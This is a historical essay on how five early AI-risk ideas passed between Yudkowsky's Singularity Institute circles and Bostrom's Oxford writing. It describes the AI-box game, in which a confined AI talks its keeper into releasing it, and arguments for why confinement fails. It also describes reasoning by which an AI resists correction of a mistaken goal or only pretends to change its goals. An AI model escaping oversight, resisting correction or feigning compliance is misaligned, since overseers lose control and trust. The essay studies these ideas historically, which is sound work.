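# How five ideas linked to the Singularity Institute and LessWrong entered Oxford writing on existential risk

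## Who were the two groups, and how did ideas pass between them?

Friendly AI, the AI-box experiment, the paperclip maximizer, coherent extrapolated volition and Pascal's mugging are five ideas from the early literature on existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The first four concern superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Pascal's mugging concerns how to reason about tiny chances of enormous outcomes.

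- Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, beneficial to humans.
- The AI-box experiment is a role-play in which one person, as a confined AI, tries by text alone to persuade another to release it.
- The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence that values only the number of paperclips and turns everything into them.
- Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and had thought longer.
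- Pascal's mugging is a problem in which a tiny chance of a vast but finite payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration.

People usually link all five ideas with Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and with the charity and websites that grew up around him. The same ideas appear in the work of Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent two decades at Oxford, and of his colleagues there. The dates suggest that the ideas did not all pass from the websites to the university. Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in 1998, two years before the charity existed, and he and Yudkowsky were already disagreeing on a public email list that year.

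### The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. "Singularity" was then the usual word for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. In 2013 the charity changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, so older papers use the first name and newer ones the second. Yudkowsky held no university post. He had left high school to teach himself, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of his book on people who work on catastrophic risks. Much of Yudkowsky's early writing appeared as web pages, mailing-list posts and blog posts, which matters when dating it. LessWrong, the discussion site that later became the best-known home for his ideas, opened in 2009.

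Bostrom had an academic background, with degrees in philosophy and computational neuroscience, among other subjects, but he associated with similar people. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, an organization for people who want to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. By 2003 he had a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin made a very large gift to the university. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed from its founding that year until it closed.

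Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the institute's closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He writes that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had long discussed risks from AI, but AI became a core part of their academic research only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That book became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI grew to around 40 staff before the Faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He adds that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that associates outside it often did most of the work of building a field.

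### The lists and blogs they shared

The two groups' earliest shared forum was the Extropians list, an email list for transhumanists that began in 1991. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to it, and Ough reports that Yudkowsky "often corresponded with Bostrom". Surviving posts support this. Late in 1998, in a thread on "Singleton and programming", Bostrom described Yudkowsky as believing that the world after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom replied that several futures might be possible, and that human choices made beforehand might decide which one came about.

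Yudkowsky and Bostrom took the disagreement further in another exchange that year. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to recognise whatever was truly moral and to be bound by it. Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral, since it might recognise what is good and still have no motive to do it. Yudkowsky later came to a similar worry and made it the centre of his work. He had heard it from Bostrom before he founded the Institute, but others had voiced it too, so the exchange does not prove that he got it from Bostrom.

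Yudkowsky later founded his own mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most extreme grade of speculation about the future). He wanted a place to discuss advanced topics without constantly going over the basics. Members of the new list remained connected to the old one. When Yudkowsky announced an *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* in February 2002, he thanked the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the older community, for lending its chat server. According to SL4's later joining instructions, the two organisations had no formal tie, but there was "considerable overlap" between the people in their chat rooms.

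Bostrom was a familiar name to this audience. On 4 September 2003 Tyler Emerson advertised *The World's First Singularity Conference*, a meeting at Stanford, to SL4 and offered its readers $50 off. His list of speakers included Bostrom twice, as chairman of the World Transhumanist Association and as author of *Anthropic Bias*. Three years later Bostrom spoke about existential risk at the Singularity Institute's own Singularity Summit. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted the transcript as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Yudkowsky in turn spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

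The closest institutional link was Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future that FHI helped to start in November 2006. Sandberg counts it among the institute's notable outreach and calls it a "seed" for LessWrong. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, was a leading contributor and later made it his personal blog. Yudkowsky also wrote there for more than two years, until LessWrong opened, and Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford could read his ideas as they came out.

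That history explains a common mistake about dates. Yudkowsky published "Pascal's Mugging" on Overcoming Bias in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. LessWrong later imported his old posts with their original dates, so the post now appears there dated 2007. People did go on to discuss Pascal's mugging on LessWrong, so it is fair to call it a LessWrong idea in that sense, but it did not first appear there.

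### The paper of 2003

A similar mistake is possible on the Oxford side, because Bostrom's first paper to draw on these ideas is older than FHI. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) gives only the Faculty of Philosophy as his address, since FHI was not founded until two years later. The paper fills six pages of *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*, which Iva Smit and others edited for an institute of systems research and cybernetics. The volume was not a prominent place to publish, and Bostrom promised only a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas".

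The argument is roughly that a superintelligence would do research better than people can, so it would speed up every other technology. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence could take days rather than years. A superintelligence's motives need not resemble human ones, and its designers would have to specify them at the start. It could quite possibly overcome any attempt to stop it, so the choice of its top goal, the one it pursues as an end in itself, might determine humanity's whole future.

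Bostrom then argues that an agent has reason to keep its top goal. Suppose an agent whose top goal is X considers changing itself into one that wants Y. If the change would make X less likely, the agent has reason to refuse, because it judges the change by its current goal. A superintelligence that begins with a friendly goal should therefore keep it, and by the same reasoning one that begins with a bad goal would keep that too. Bostrom limits the argument to minds with a definite, clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and he takes this as a reason to give a superintelligence such a goal.

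In the last part of the paper, Bostrom argues that the way to keep overall risk lowest is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If superintelligence is possible, he reasons, someone will probably build it sooner or later, and it could then help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive its risks and then those of superintelligence as well.

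Four of the five ideas, all but Pascal's mugging, appear in some form. Bostrom mentions a confined AI that talks its way out, friendliness as a top goal, and a superintelligence that makes paperclips. He also suggests asking a superintelligence how we would have judged things after much longer thought. A year later, Yudkowsky gave the name CEV to a proposal of that general kind.

The paper has eight notes, each giving only an author and year. Two cite Yudkowsky, note 5 for his web page on the AI-box experiment and note 6 for his long online text *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom cites himself in three others. He gives no note for the paperclips or for the suggestion about longer thought.

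The paper exists in more than one version. Bostrom describes the text on his website as "slightly revised" from the printed one. In his PDF, the reference for *Creating Friendly AI* gives the Singularity Institute's old web address, while the web version gives MIRI's, so somebody has updated the reference list since. Susan Schneider's anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* also reprinted the paper in 2009, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed that reprint on its site. The two notes are the same in both online versions, so the revisions cast little doubt on them. But an argument that depends on the exact wording of a sentence in 2003 would need the printed volume.

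### Credit for a name, an idea and an example

For each of the five ideas, it helps to ask who coined the name, who had the thought (perhaps under another name or none), who supplied the example that made it memorable, and who first published it, since these may be different people. It also helps to ask whether the later author cited the earlier one at the relevant point, thanked them in an acknowledgement, or said nothing. An author can credit a colleague for a name while treating the thought behind it as common property, or borrow an example to make a different point.

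Bostrom's two notes citing Yudkowsky leave unclear exactly which ideas came from him. Note 5 follows a sentence about "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence could persuade its handlers to release it. On the most natural reading, the note credits Yudkowsky with the evidence but leaves open who first thought of such an escape. Note 6 is attached to the sentence that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. It gives only "(Yudkowsky 2003)", so Bostrom might be crediting him with the word "friendliness", the goal, or the whole approach.

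It is especially hard to establish who had an idea first when it was discussed on an email list. The Extropians' discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers. Posts from 1996 and 1997 have since turned up in a public copy, but most of the list's first five years is still unavailable. Even the public part was hard to find for a long time, because its server was configured to exclude search engines. The earliest post anyone can find is therefore only the earliest that survives publicly, and a claim to have said something on the list in 1995, for example, may be impossible to confirm or refute.

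Text also moved between mailing lists and print without leaving much trace. On 4 August 1998, Bostrom posted *FAQ: superintelligence* to the Extropians list. It defined superintelligence as a mind much better than even the cleverest people at almost everything, "including general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills". The 2003 paper opens with almost the same words and cites his 1998 journal article in a note. Reusing his own material was harmless, but someone who had only the printed paper couldn't know that several hundred transhumanists might have read the definition five years earlier. Other people's ideas could pass from the lists into print in the same way.

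Bostrom's best-known argument of those years, that we may be living in a computer simulation, is dated to both 2001 and 2003. In *New website: The Simulation Argument*, a post of 1 December 2001, he told the list's members that he had just finished the paper and that they had already discussed a "leaked" earlier version. The journal published it in 2003, the year given on the Future of Humanity Institute's list of key papers, which labels it "pre-FHI". Ough uses the publication year in his book but the completion year in his magazine history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Web pages can also have more than one date, because their authors can revise them in place. Bostrom dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although the Singularity Institute first released it in 2001.

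Dated documents are better evidence than memory. When Ough asked about the dinners at which Bostrom is supposed to have won over James Martin, Bostrom could no longer recall which dinner had happened when, even though they concerned the founding of his own institute. People are less likely to remember who first made a passing remark about paperclips.

A missing citation is hard to interpret. The author may think the idea is original, may regard it as something everyone on the list was saying, may have forgotten where it came from, or may have lacked room in a six-page paper. On one page of the 2003 paper, Bostrom twice cites web texts by a writer with no academic post, so reluctance to cite the internet does not seem enough to explain the passages he left uncited.

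## What was Friendly AI, and what did Bostrom keep of it?

The online text Bostrom cited for friendliness is nearly 280 pages long in its current PDF, and only a small part of it concerns what an AI should value. Most of it is a theory of how to build a mind that keeps good goals while rewriting itself, but still lets its programmers correct mistakes in how they stated those goals. Bostrom could hardly have included that theory in a six-page paper.

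According to the version history in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky put an unfinished section on Friendly AI online in January 2001, circulated a draft for comment among transhumanists in April, and released version 1.0 on 15 June. The PDF is newer. It carries MIRI's name, and its reference list includes an article by Bostrom dated 2002. But the version history ends in June 2001, so the PDF's arguments are probably the ones Bostrom could have read.

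### What the capital F meant

Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to AI systems advanced enough to make plans about the real world. The capital letter marks a technical term. He meant only that the AI would behave in ways people would roughly call friendly, not that it would have human friendship instincts.

For most of the text he assumes a fairly simple version, which he calls "volition-based Friendliness". Such an AI avoids causing anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to do something about them when it sees them happening, and tries to fulfil people's requests. It largely lets each person decide what is good for them.

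Near the end he gives a deeper definition, because he did not want the outcome to depend on who the programmers happened to be. He pictures a human mind as three layers: the complex machinery that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of feeling that vary along a bell curve, and the personal layer of beliefs and ideas. Friendliness should rest on the first two, added up over all of humanity. Selfish attitudes then mostly cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones reinforce each other. (He replaced this definition with CEV in 2004.)

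Yudkowsky did not think the definition was the main difficulty. He distinguished between getting an AI to decide a case correctly, getting it to learn what is right, and getting it to want to learn. He thought only the last problem was unique to Friendly AI. The others resembled ordinary problems of skill and knowledge, and an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to help with them if it wanted to.

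### How the design protects goals and corrects them

The design rests on the difference between supergoals, which are the AI's ultimate ends, and subgoals, which are means to them. A subgoal has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to a supergoal, so the AI calculates value backward from its supergoals. In one of Yudkowsky's worked examples, an action A has a desirability of 14.81, and an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A. E therefore gets a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If A's desirability later falls to 10.06, E's falls to 8.35.

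In a Friendly AI, Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI's other goals get all their value from it, so Friendliness never has to outweigh them. For instance, the AI would want to improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to read and rewrite its own code. He thought it would eventually discard any rule that programmers had added but that it had no reason of its own to keep, like Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans. If a fast sorting algorithm were deleted, he argues, a competent self-improving AI would sooner or later reinvent it because it has a use for one. He wanted an AI to recreate the features that keep it Friendly in the same way if they were deleted.

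People on mailing lists often asked him what would stop the AI from editing its goal. He answered that it would not want to. The AI can predict that unFriendly goals would lead to unFriendly actions, which are bad by its present goals. He gave the example of Gandhi, who was free to become evil but cared about people and would have hurt them by doing so.

Yudkowsky shows that the same reasoning can also lead an AI to resist having a mistaken goal corrected. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. Its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI resists because it predicts that its future self will fulfil all three of its current goals if it keeps G3, but only two if G3 is deleted.

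His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its own supergoals. It would treat the goals in its code as hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, and the programmers' statements as evidence about it. He called this "external reference semantics", and in its simplest form it uses ordinary Bayesian updating. In his worked example, which concerns a subgoal, the AI starts with 10% confidence that curiosity leads to discoveries. It estimates a 90% chance that the programmers would say so if it were true, and a 0.01% chance if it were false. When they do say so, its confidence rises to 99.9%. An AI that reasoned about Friendliness in this way would have a motive to accept correction, because keeping its present goals might defeat the real one.

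Yudkowsky saw that this could go wrong too. If the designers are careless, the AI may start to pursue whatever signal adjusts its goals. In a comic dialogue, an AI concludes that it should maximise its programmer's satisfaction with its goal system and offers to rewire his brain. As a further remedy, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to regard its own code as the work of fallible people, with no more authority than a remark typed at the keyboard.

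He also wanted the AI to agree to safeguards. For example, it should reason that if a future version of itself wanted to hide its thoughts from the programmers, that version was more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason. None of this was a working program, and he described one of his main conclusions as "still very tentative".

### Yudkowsky's change of view

Two and a half years earlier, Yudkowsky had opposed the aim itself. In their 1998 exchange about whether a superintelligence would be moral, Bostrom proposed giving it strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that set great value on human survival. Moral or not, Bostrom added, people would want to make sure that such minds were kind to humans. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil".

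His objection was partly practical, because nobody could foresee everything that a built-in value would imply. A machine built to preserve human life, but with too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to change, and leave them screaming. He also thought it wrong in principle to program in a particular set of answers. He thought the AI should look for the correct ones, and its makers should not bias the result, even if those answers did not favour humans.

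Yudkowsky held to this position through the winter. In February 1999, list members were arguing about "posthuman mind control", and Bostrom quoted him as claiming a formal result that posthuman minds would find their own goals whatever goals they started with. Bostrom had first responded to the claim with "What?!?". On 25 February Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs no initial goals, that superintelligences probably have no goal systems at all, and that an absolutely constant goal system is "a chimera". Bostrom answered that acting intelligently means acting for a purpose, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals.

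By January 2001 Yudkowsky was writing a manual for giving an AI one supergoal and helping it keep that goal. In a footnote he mentions his "philosophical transition from objective morality to Friendliness" as something some readers already knew about. He does not mention Bostrom there. The change must have come between those posts of early 1999 and the manual's first draft.

Yudkowsky's view changed less than it seems, because he kept the practical half of the old objection. In 2001 he still thought it hopeless to write down a fixed list of values, and he still hoped for an AI that would act rightly even if all its programmers were wrong about what was right. He would even have accepted an objective morality, if anyone could find one. But he was no longer confident that a mind would arrive at what was right from any starting point. He now thought that an AI probably needed some correct Friendliness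 content to begin with, which its makers had to supply. Bostrom had held that position in 1998.

### What Bostrom took in 2003

Bostrom writes that the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial seems to be to endow it with "philanthropic values". The next sentence, which carries the note, is "Its top goal should be friendliness." He does not capitalize "friendliness", and a page later he calls the same thing "the supergoal of philanthropy". He leaves open how exactly to understand friendliness and how to implement it, the two questions Yudkowsky tries to answer in his text.

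Bostrom is more interested in who should benefit. He would include at least all humans and probably many other sentient creatures, and he warns against a superintelligence that serves only its creators or the people who commissioned it. He also thinks the exact division may not matter much, because if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life.

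*Creating Friendly AI* contains an idea similar to that last one. Yudkowsky required that whatever any individual might win or lose from the unsettled details be tiny compared with the gain that everyone shares. He also defines the word "supergoal", which Bostrom uses twice without a note. Neither overlap proves borrowing. Anyone who imagines enormous wealth could easily reach the point about shares, and both men had spent years in the same discussions. Still, the overlaps suggest that Bostrom may have taken slightly more from the text than a single word.

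Bostrom left out nearly all of the design. His paper has no uncertain supergoals, no AI that treats its code as fallible evidence, and no safeguards by consent. Its nearest equivalent is the suggestion that people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. That idea need not have come from Yudkowsky, since Bostrom had already proposed on 25 February 1999 giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its human creators intended them.

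Bostrom did not need Yudkowsky for the aim either. He had wanted built-in moral drives in December 1998, when Yudkowsky called the idea immoral, and in February 1999 he asked for fundamental values that included respect for human rights. He did not use the word "friendliness" in those posts. So the note most plausibly credits Yudkowsky with that word, and perhaps also refers readers to him for the detail that a six-page paper had to leave out.

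### Does a friendly agent stay friendly?

After the note, Bostrom argues, without a citation, that an agent judges any new top goal by the one it already has. He calls the point "elementary" and illustrates it with friendship. Someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, he writes, because a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. In the same way, an agent refuses a new goal if adopting it would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. It usually would, since an agent with a new goal has no reason to go out of its way for the old one.

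*Creating Friendly AI* already contains this argument. It uses Gandhi as its example where Bostrom uses a friend, and its comparison between fulfilling three goals and fulfilling two is the same calculation. If these two texts were the only evidence, Bostrom would seem to have taken an argument from Yudkowsky and credited him only with a word.

The mailing list tells against this. In that February 1999 thread another member, Billy Brown, suggested that a superintelligence would sooner or later improve its own goal system. Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?" Three days later Bostrom gave his own view. People revise their lesser values by the standard of more fundamental ones, but they do not deliberately and rationally change the fundamental ones. (He allowed an exception for what he called the "mind-scan situation", which he had raised in an earlier message.)

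Yudkowsky told him the same day that this was simply wrong, unless he had misunderstood. He said that people switch fundamental values all the time, for example when they change religion. His own, he said, had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the singularity, and then to doing what is right.

Bostrom gave three answers. Fundamental values can change without anyone choosing it, as at puberty. The values people profess are often an official policy rather than what drives them. And when people find that two of their supposedly fundamental values conflict, they settle on a weighted mixture, which shows that neither was fundamental on its own. Yudkowsky then asked whether "fundamental" just meant "whatever doesn't change". The question matters because, if it did, Bostrom's claim would be true by definition and would have no bearing on real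 machines.

Bostrom replied on 3 March with an imaginary robot, RatioBot, which lives on a computer screen. It has a list that gives a value to every possible state of its world. A module simulates all its possible actions ten moves ahead and picks the sequence that leads to the best state. An improved version can look further ahead and set itself subgoals. The list holds the robot's fundamental values, and the subgoals are intermediate ones. Under this definition, a value can count as fundamental even if it changes. But RatioBot can't rewrite its list, so the example doesn't show what a robot would do if it could.

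Bostrom had therefore defended the core of the argument against Yudkowsky two years before *Creating Friendly AI*, and had no obvious reason to cite that text for it. If either of them took the argument from the other, Yudkowsky may have taken it from Bostrom. Yudkowsky credits nobody for it when he answers the question about self-modification, either in his main text or in his list of frequently asked questions.

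In the 1999 posts, though, Bostrom's point was roughly that an agent has no higher standard by which to judge a new fundamental value. The later version, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it changed and judges the result by its present goal, appears in Yudkowsky's text in 2001 and in Bostrom's paper in 2003. Either man could have made this small change independently, but Bostrom may have found the clearer version in Yudkowsky's text, which his paper cites a few lines earlier.

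The argument holds up well within its limits. As Bostrom says, it covers only deliberate changes, so a programming error or damaged memory could still alter the goal. It also assumes that the agent can foresee the effects of changing its own code. And q is sometimes greater than p. Yudkowsky gives the case of an AI that will be destroyed unless it changes its goals. Such an AI might serve its present goals better by changing them, or better still by only pretending to. Bostrom's friend is also an odd illustration, because he is human and the argument need not apply to humans.

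The larger difficulty is that a superintelligence would protect a bad goal too. One of the main risks Bostrom named was that a well-meaning team would make a mistake in designing the goal system, yet the explicit top goal he recommended would lead the superintelligence to defend that mistake. Yudkowsky also wanted a single, explicit supergoal, but he listed preserving its current content as a tendency to avoid, and much of his theory was about how to prevent it. This was the most important part of Friendly AI that Bostrom omitted in 2003.

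### Hibbard's criticism

Not everyone thought this theory was good enough to keep. On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard sent SL4 and another AI mailing list a critique of *Creating Friendly AI* and of the shorter guidelines that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had released with it. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) introduces him as an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the author of *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

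In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected first that the most powerful AIs would belong to corporations and governments, which would build in their own aims of profit and power. He thought only a public movement and government regulation could force them to protect everyone's interests, but Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation as unworkable. He also objected that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. He argued that the full definition of Friendliness was no help at the start, because an AI would need to be superintelligent before it could analyse humanity's shared layers, and until then its programmers would choose what it learned. Finally, he thought Bayesian reasoning was not a sufficient model of intelligence without learning from experience and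 reward.

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He conceded the point about undefined terms, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete", and found it alarming that he did not have the full specification. He also agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI, though he thought a young AI should stay out of the real world in the meantime. He rejected the point about Bayesian reasoning outright because he believed that learning from reward follows from such reasoning.

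Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about politics because they saw the danger differently. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself very quickly, and thought that anyone who tried to build a selfish one would lack the understanding to control it. He thought such people might destroy the world by accident but would not rule it, so he saw nothing to gain from a fight over whose values the AI should have. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help, and Hibbard drafted one. Bostrom's worry in the same year about an AI that serves only those who commissioned it is closer to Hibbard's view than to Yudkowsky's, though Bostrom proposed no regulation.

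Hibbard planned to have an AI value human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. According to Yudkowsky, either a drug that made everyone euphoric or an enormous number of tiny mannequins would satisfy that goal. The AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that this assumed a superintelligence worse than ordinary people at telling humans from dolls. That reply misses part of the objection, because an AI might know that a mannequin is not a person and still prefer mannequins if its goal rewards the expression and not the person behind it.

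By then Yudkowsky had published CEV. Hibbard granted that the newer theory had removed the undefined terms, but he thought it still neglected politics and didn't explain which values would guide an AI while it was learning. The older text soon stopped serving as a statement of Yudkowsky's views. In an announcement that Hibbard (2006) replied to in June 2006, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* to a newer paper.

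## How did the AI-box experiment become evidence in an Oxford paper?

Bostrom's other citation of Yudkowsky in 2003, in note 5, was to a web page about a game called the AI-box experiment. Just before the note, Bostrom describes a "fettered superintelligence" that runs on an isolated computer and can exchange only text with the rest of the world. He cites "preliminary experimental evidence" that it would talk its handlers into releasing it. This evidence consisted of two conversations over private chat in 2002. Yudkowsky played the confined AI in both, and the other player let him out each time.

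### The argument before the game

Both the proposal to confine a superhuman AI and the objection to it predate Yudkowsky's experiment. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, credits the proposal to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology. Drexler thought people could restrain such machines with built-in rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

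Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with little data from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. A year of the prisoner's time would be about half a minute of the masters'. Vinge had little doubt that within some years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to bring freedom. This prisoner is only faster than the masters, but Vinge expected some superhuman minds to differ profoundly from ours in kind as well.

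He was not satisfied with built-in rules either. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

By the end of the 1990s, members of the Extropians list were discussing an AI that only talks to its keeper. *Re: purpose of AIs*, a post from December 1999, describes a mildly superhuman AI on an isolated computer that can output only to a text terminal. Its keeper starts out absolutely determined not to release it. The writer thought this "might be a fair fight", at least until the AI got to talk to the keeper.

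On 2 October 2000, in another post, Dan Fabulich made almost exactly the point that Bostrom would later make in print. James Rogers had suggested putting hard limits on an AI's resources until better safeguards were ready. Fabulich replied that an AI markedly smarter than its keepers could convince them to let it out, and sooner or later probably would. They could prevent this by cutting off all communication, but then they would have "a giant space heater" and no reason to keep it running.

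Bostrom's sentence is closer to Fabulich's post than to Vinge's essay. Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving advice whose full effects its masters apparently fail to notice, whereas in Bostrom's and Fabulich's versions the handlers decide to release the AI. Bostrom cites Vinge's essay earlier in the paper for the hypothesis that superintelligence may arrive suddenly, but he gives no source for the argument about confinement. He may have thought that by then it needed none.

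Yudkowsky also treated the argument as a familiar one. He opened *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), his 6 July announcement of the games to the Extropians list, with a made-up conversation about confining an AI, and then asked whether it sounded familiar.

### The two games

In that conversation, the person who favours confinement cannot imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to make him release it. Yudkowsky proposed a test in which he would play the AI and the doubter would play the "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as he liked. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the AI was still confined at the end, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper.

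Nathan Russell played against Yudkowsky in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July with $20. Both released him. Yudkowsky estimated that the second game lasted about four hours. He explained that a gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, but the AI could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing.

The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules for future players and put it on the web page that Bostrom later cited. Under these rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it, so a trick does not count. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the story. The gatekeeper may refuse for no reason or drop out of character, but must keep talking until the minimum time is up. If the gatekeeper tests the AI within the story, the AI player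 decides what the test finds.

Yudkowsky writes on the page that he kept to the AI's side of these rules in both games. He wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's side too.

Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree. When a list member who posted as Zero Powers asked whether the conversations were still secret, Yudkowsky answered that secrecy was part of the point. People who read a transcript would say that it wouldn't have convinced them, and he wanted to make that harder. He added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". (A root password gives its holder complete control of a computer.)

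### How the mailing list reacted

Hal Finney, a software developer on the list, wrote on 8 July that he would never have believed two hours of talk could change the minds of people who seemed firmly committed. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky could do this, a superintelligence should be far better at it.

But Finney also wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he did not know what they imagined would happen if they gave in, or why they wanted to keep the AI confined at all. He proposed that before each game, other people question the gatekeeper in public and suggest reasons for holding out. Readers could then see how strong the commitment was, and a change of mind would be more impressive. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and said he would suggest it next time. His page now includes Finney's proposal among its recommendations from readers.

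Michael Wiik called the idea "ridiculous" and was not sure what such games would prove. He pointed out that the person playing the AI might lie, and that the first lie could be agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that cheating would not help, because the gatekeeper had the final say on what broke the rules and had to announce the release himself. He said that people planned to keep an AI confined until it convinced them that it was Friendly, and could not imagine being talked into releasing it against their will. The experiment was meant to show that they were wrong.

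Colin Hales thought that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but answered that some people would still argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or for confining an AI only after training it outside. He thought all of this would be irrelevant if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep an AI in.

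Anders Sandberg, who later became a researcher at Oxford, suggested running the scenario as a role-playing session, with a setting that gave the players stronger reasons to keep the AI confined and perhaps with a committee of gatekeepers. He thought he might try it with his own gaming group.

Yudkowsky asked him to label any such session as role-playing when he reported it. Role-players, he said, want a contest that either side could win. The experiment was meant to settle a disputed question, and it would have done so even if the AI's player had no chance of winning. This distinction concerns the purpose of the games, though, and people acted out parts in both.

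### "Experimental" or "anecdotal"?

Yudkowsky's page now makes a much weaker claim about the results than Bostrom does. Yudkowsky writes that although he sometimes calls the game an experiment, the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. Anyone who compares the page with the 2003 paper could conclude that Bostrom presented an anecdote as an experiment, against Yudkowsky's own advice.

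The dates do not establish that Bostrom ever saw the caveat. The page has a copyright date of 2002, and Bostrom cited it at the address that Yudkowsky gave in his announcement that July. But Yudkowsky has revised the page at least twice since then. The present text includes Finney's proposal, which Finney made two days after the announcement, and mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that the charity adopted only in 2013. The caveat may have been there from the beginning, or Yudkowsky may have added it after Bostrom's paper came out.

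Yudkowsky was less cautious on the mailing list that month. He took up Wiik's word and told him what the experiment "proves", and in his reply to Sandberg he insisted that the experiment was different from role-playing. If Bostrom followed the discussion, he would have seen Yudkowsky make stronger claims than the one in Bostrom's paper, and would have added the cautious word "preliminary" himself.

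Even so, "experimental" was a generous word. Readers of an academic volume would probably expect a fixed procedure and a record they could examine, but Yudkowsky had written most of the rules after the games, and the record was secret. Bostrom does not mention either fact, or that there had been only two games, or that a human had played the AI. He also strengthens his claim from one sentence to the next, first saying that a superintelligence "might" be able to talk its way out, and then that there is evidence that this "would" be the case.

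Bostrom's note was still fair to Yudkowsky, since the results were Yudkowsky's and the argument was older. The name "AI Box Experiment" appears only in Bostrom's list of references.

### What the games can show

The people Yudkowsky was arguing with thought that no words could make them release an AI once they had made up their minds. Two games are enough to cast doubt on this, because refuting a claim that something cannot happen doesn't require a large sample. If Russell and McFadzean sincerely believed the claim about themselves, they were wrong. Finney's question about their commitment matters because the games refuted very little if the two had only said that they were firm.

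Extending this to a superintelligence requires a further argument. Finney argued that a far cleverer mind should do better than Yudkowsky did. That is plausible, but it assumes that a real keeper would be in roughly the same position as the two players, who knew there was no AI. Russell lost the chance of $10 by giving in, and he put nobody in danger. A real keeper might be risking everyone's life, though he might also believe that releasing the AI would do enormous good.

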